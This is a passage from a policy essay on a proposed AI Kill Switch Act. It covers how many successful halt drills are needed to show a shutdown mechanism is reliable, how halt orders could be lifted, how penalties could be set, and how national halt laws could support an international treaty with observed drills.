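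Drills matter because the mechanism may fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September. But a few successful drills are weak evidence that it works. A mechanism that fails one time in ten has about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of passing 12 independent monthly drills in a row. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 10% would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. At one drill a month, that would take almost two and a half years, by which time the company would have replaced much of the software. For the same confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, the regulator would need 59 successes in a row.

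A regulator would therefore need evidence beyond full drills. Companies stop jobs for ordinary reasons every day, and a regulator could require them to record how long each stop took and whether it worked. Full drills would then test what routine stops don't, such as whether staff can be reached at night and whether cloud partners respond. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for an hour would cost a tolerable $200,000, plus the cost of the time the restart takes.

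An embedded evaluator would be well placed to choose when to hold a drill and to time it. The auditors that Illinois will require, or those in the White House Accord, could do the same if halt tests were part of their job. The bill exempts companies' submissions from public-records requests, which is sensible for details an attacker could use. The regulator could still publish how often each company's drills succeeded.

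A company could obey an order under the AI Kill Switch Act and never learn what it had to do to get the order lifted. The June order ended through 18 days of negotiation. A better law would require each order to state the danger, the evidence that would show the danger had passed, and who would judge that evidence. If the government couldn't state these things within a few days, that would be a reason to let the order lapse.

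Penalties should also rise with a company's turnover. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which equals 75 days of fines at the American bill's highest daily rate.

### From a national duty to a treaty

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal website Just Security, that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A rule requiring developers to be able to carry out a halt within a set time, and to record their drills, would meet that standard better than most AI rules do, because the main result of a drill is the number of minutes the halt took.

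Treaties often work through national law. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to criminalize the activities it bans. Countries that already had compatible halt laws could likewise agree to use them together, which should be quicker than creating a new body with power over companies everywhere. Speed matters if AI is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it, as Karoum (2026) contends in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*.

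As written, the AI Kill Switch Act could not be used to carry out an internationally agreed halt. The Secretary may order a halt only after an incident with a covered system, so if China agreed to stop training on a certain day, the Secretary would have no authority to make American companies stop too. Congress would have to add a treaty obligation as a second trigger and extend the duty to training. The first change could be made in a sentence, but the second would meet much more resistance because it would affect every company's next model, not just the occasional faulty one.

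The countries would also need similar time limits. If American companies had to stop within an hour and Chinese companies within a week, a large Chinese cluster could keep training for most of that week after the American ones had stopped. Neither side would knowingly accept that, so halt latency would be one of the first figures negotiators would have to agree on.

National audits alone would not satisfy a rival government. Each government could let the other's observers watch a drill, which reveals less than most inspections because the observers need to see power use and network traffic fall, but not what the chips were computing. Domestic law would have to permit these visits. If an American statute kept all drill results confidential, Congress might have to amend it before a visit could take place.

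A duty on companies would also leave out governments' own projects. The American bill covers only businesses with large sales, so a military laboratory training a frontier model would be exempt. A rival would notice that exemption, and a treaty that relied on national halt laws would have to remove it.
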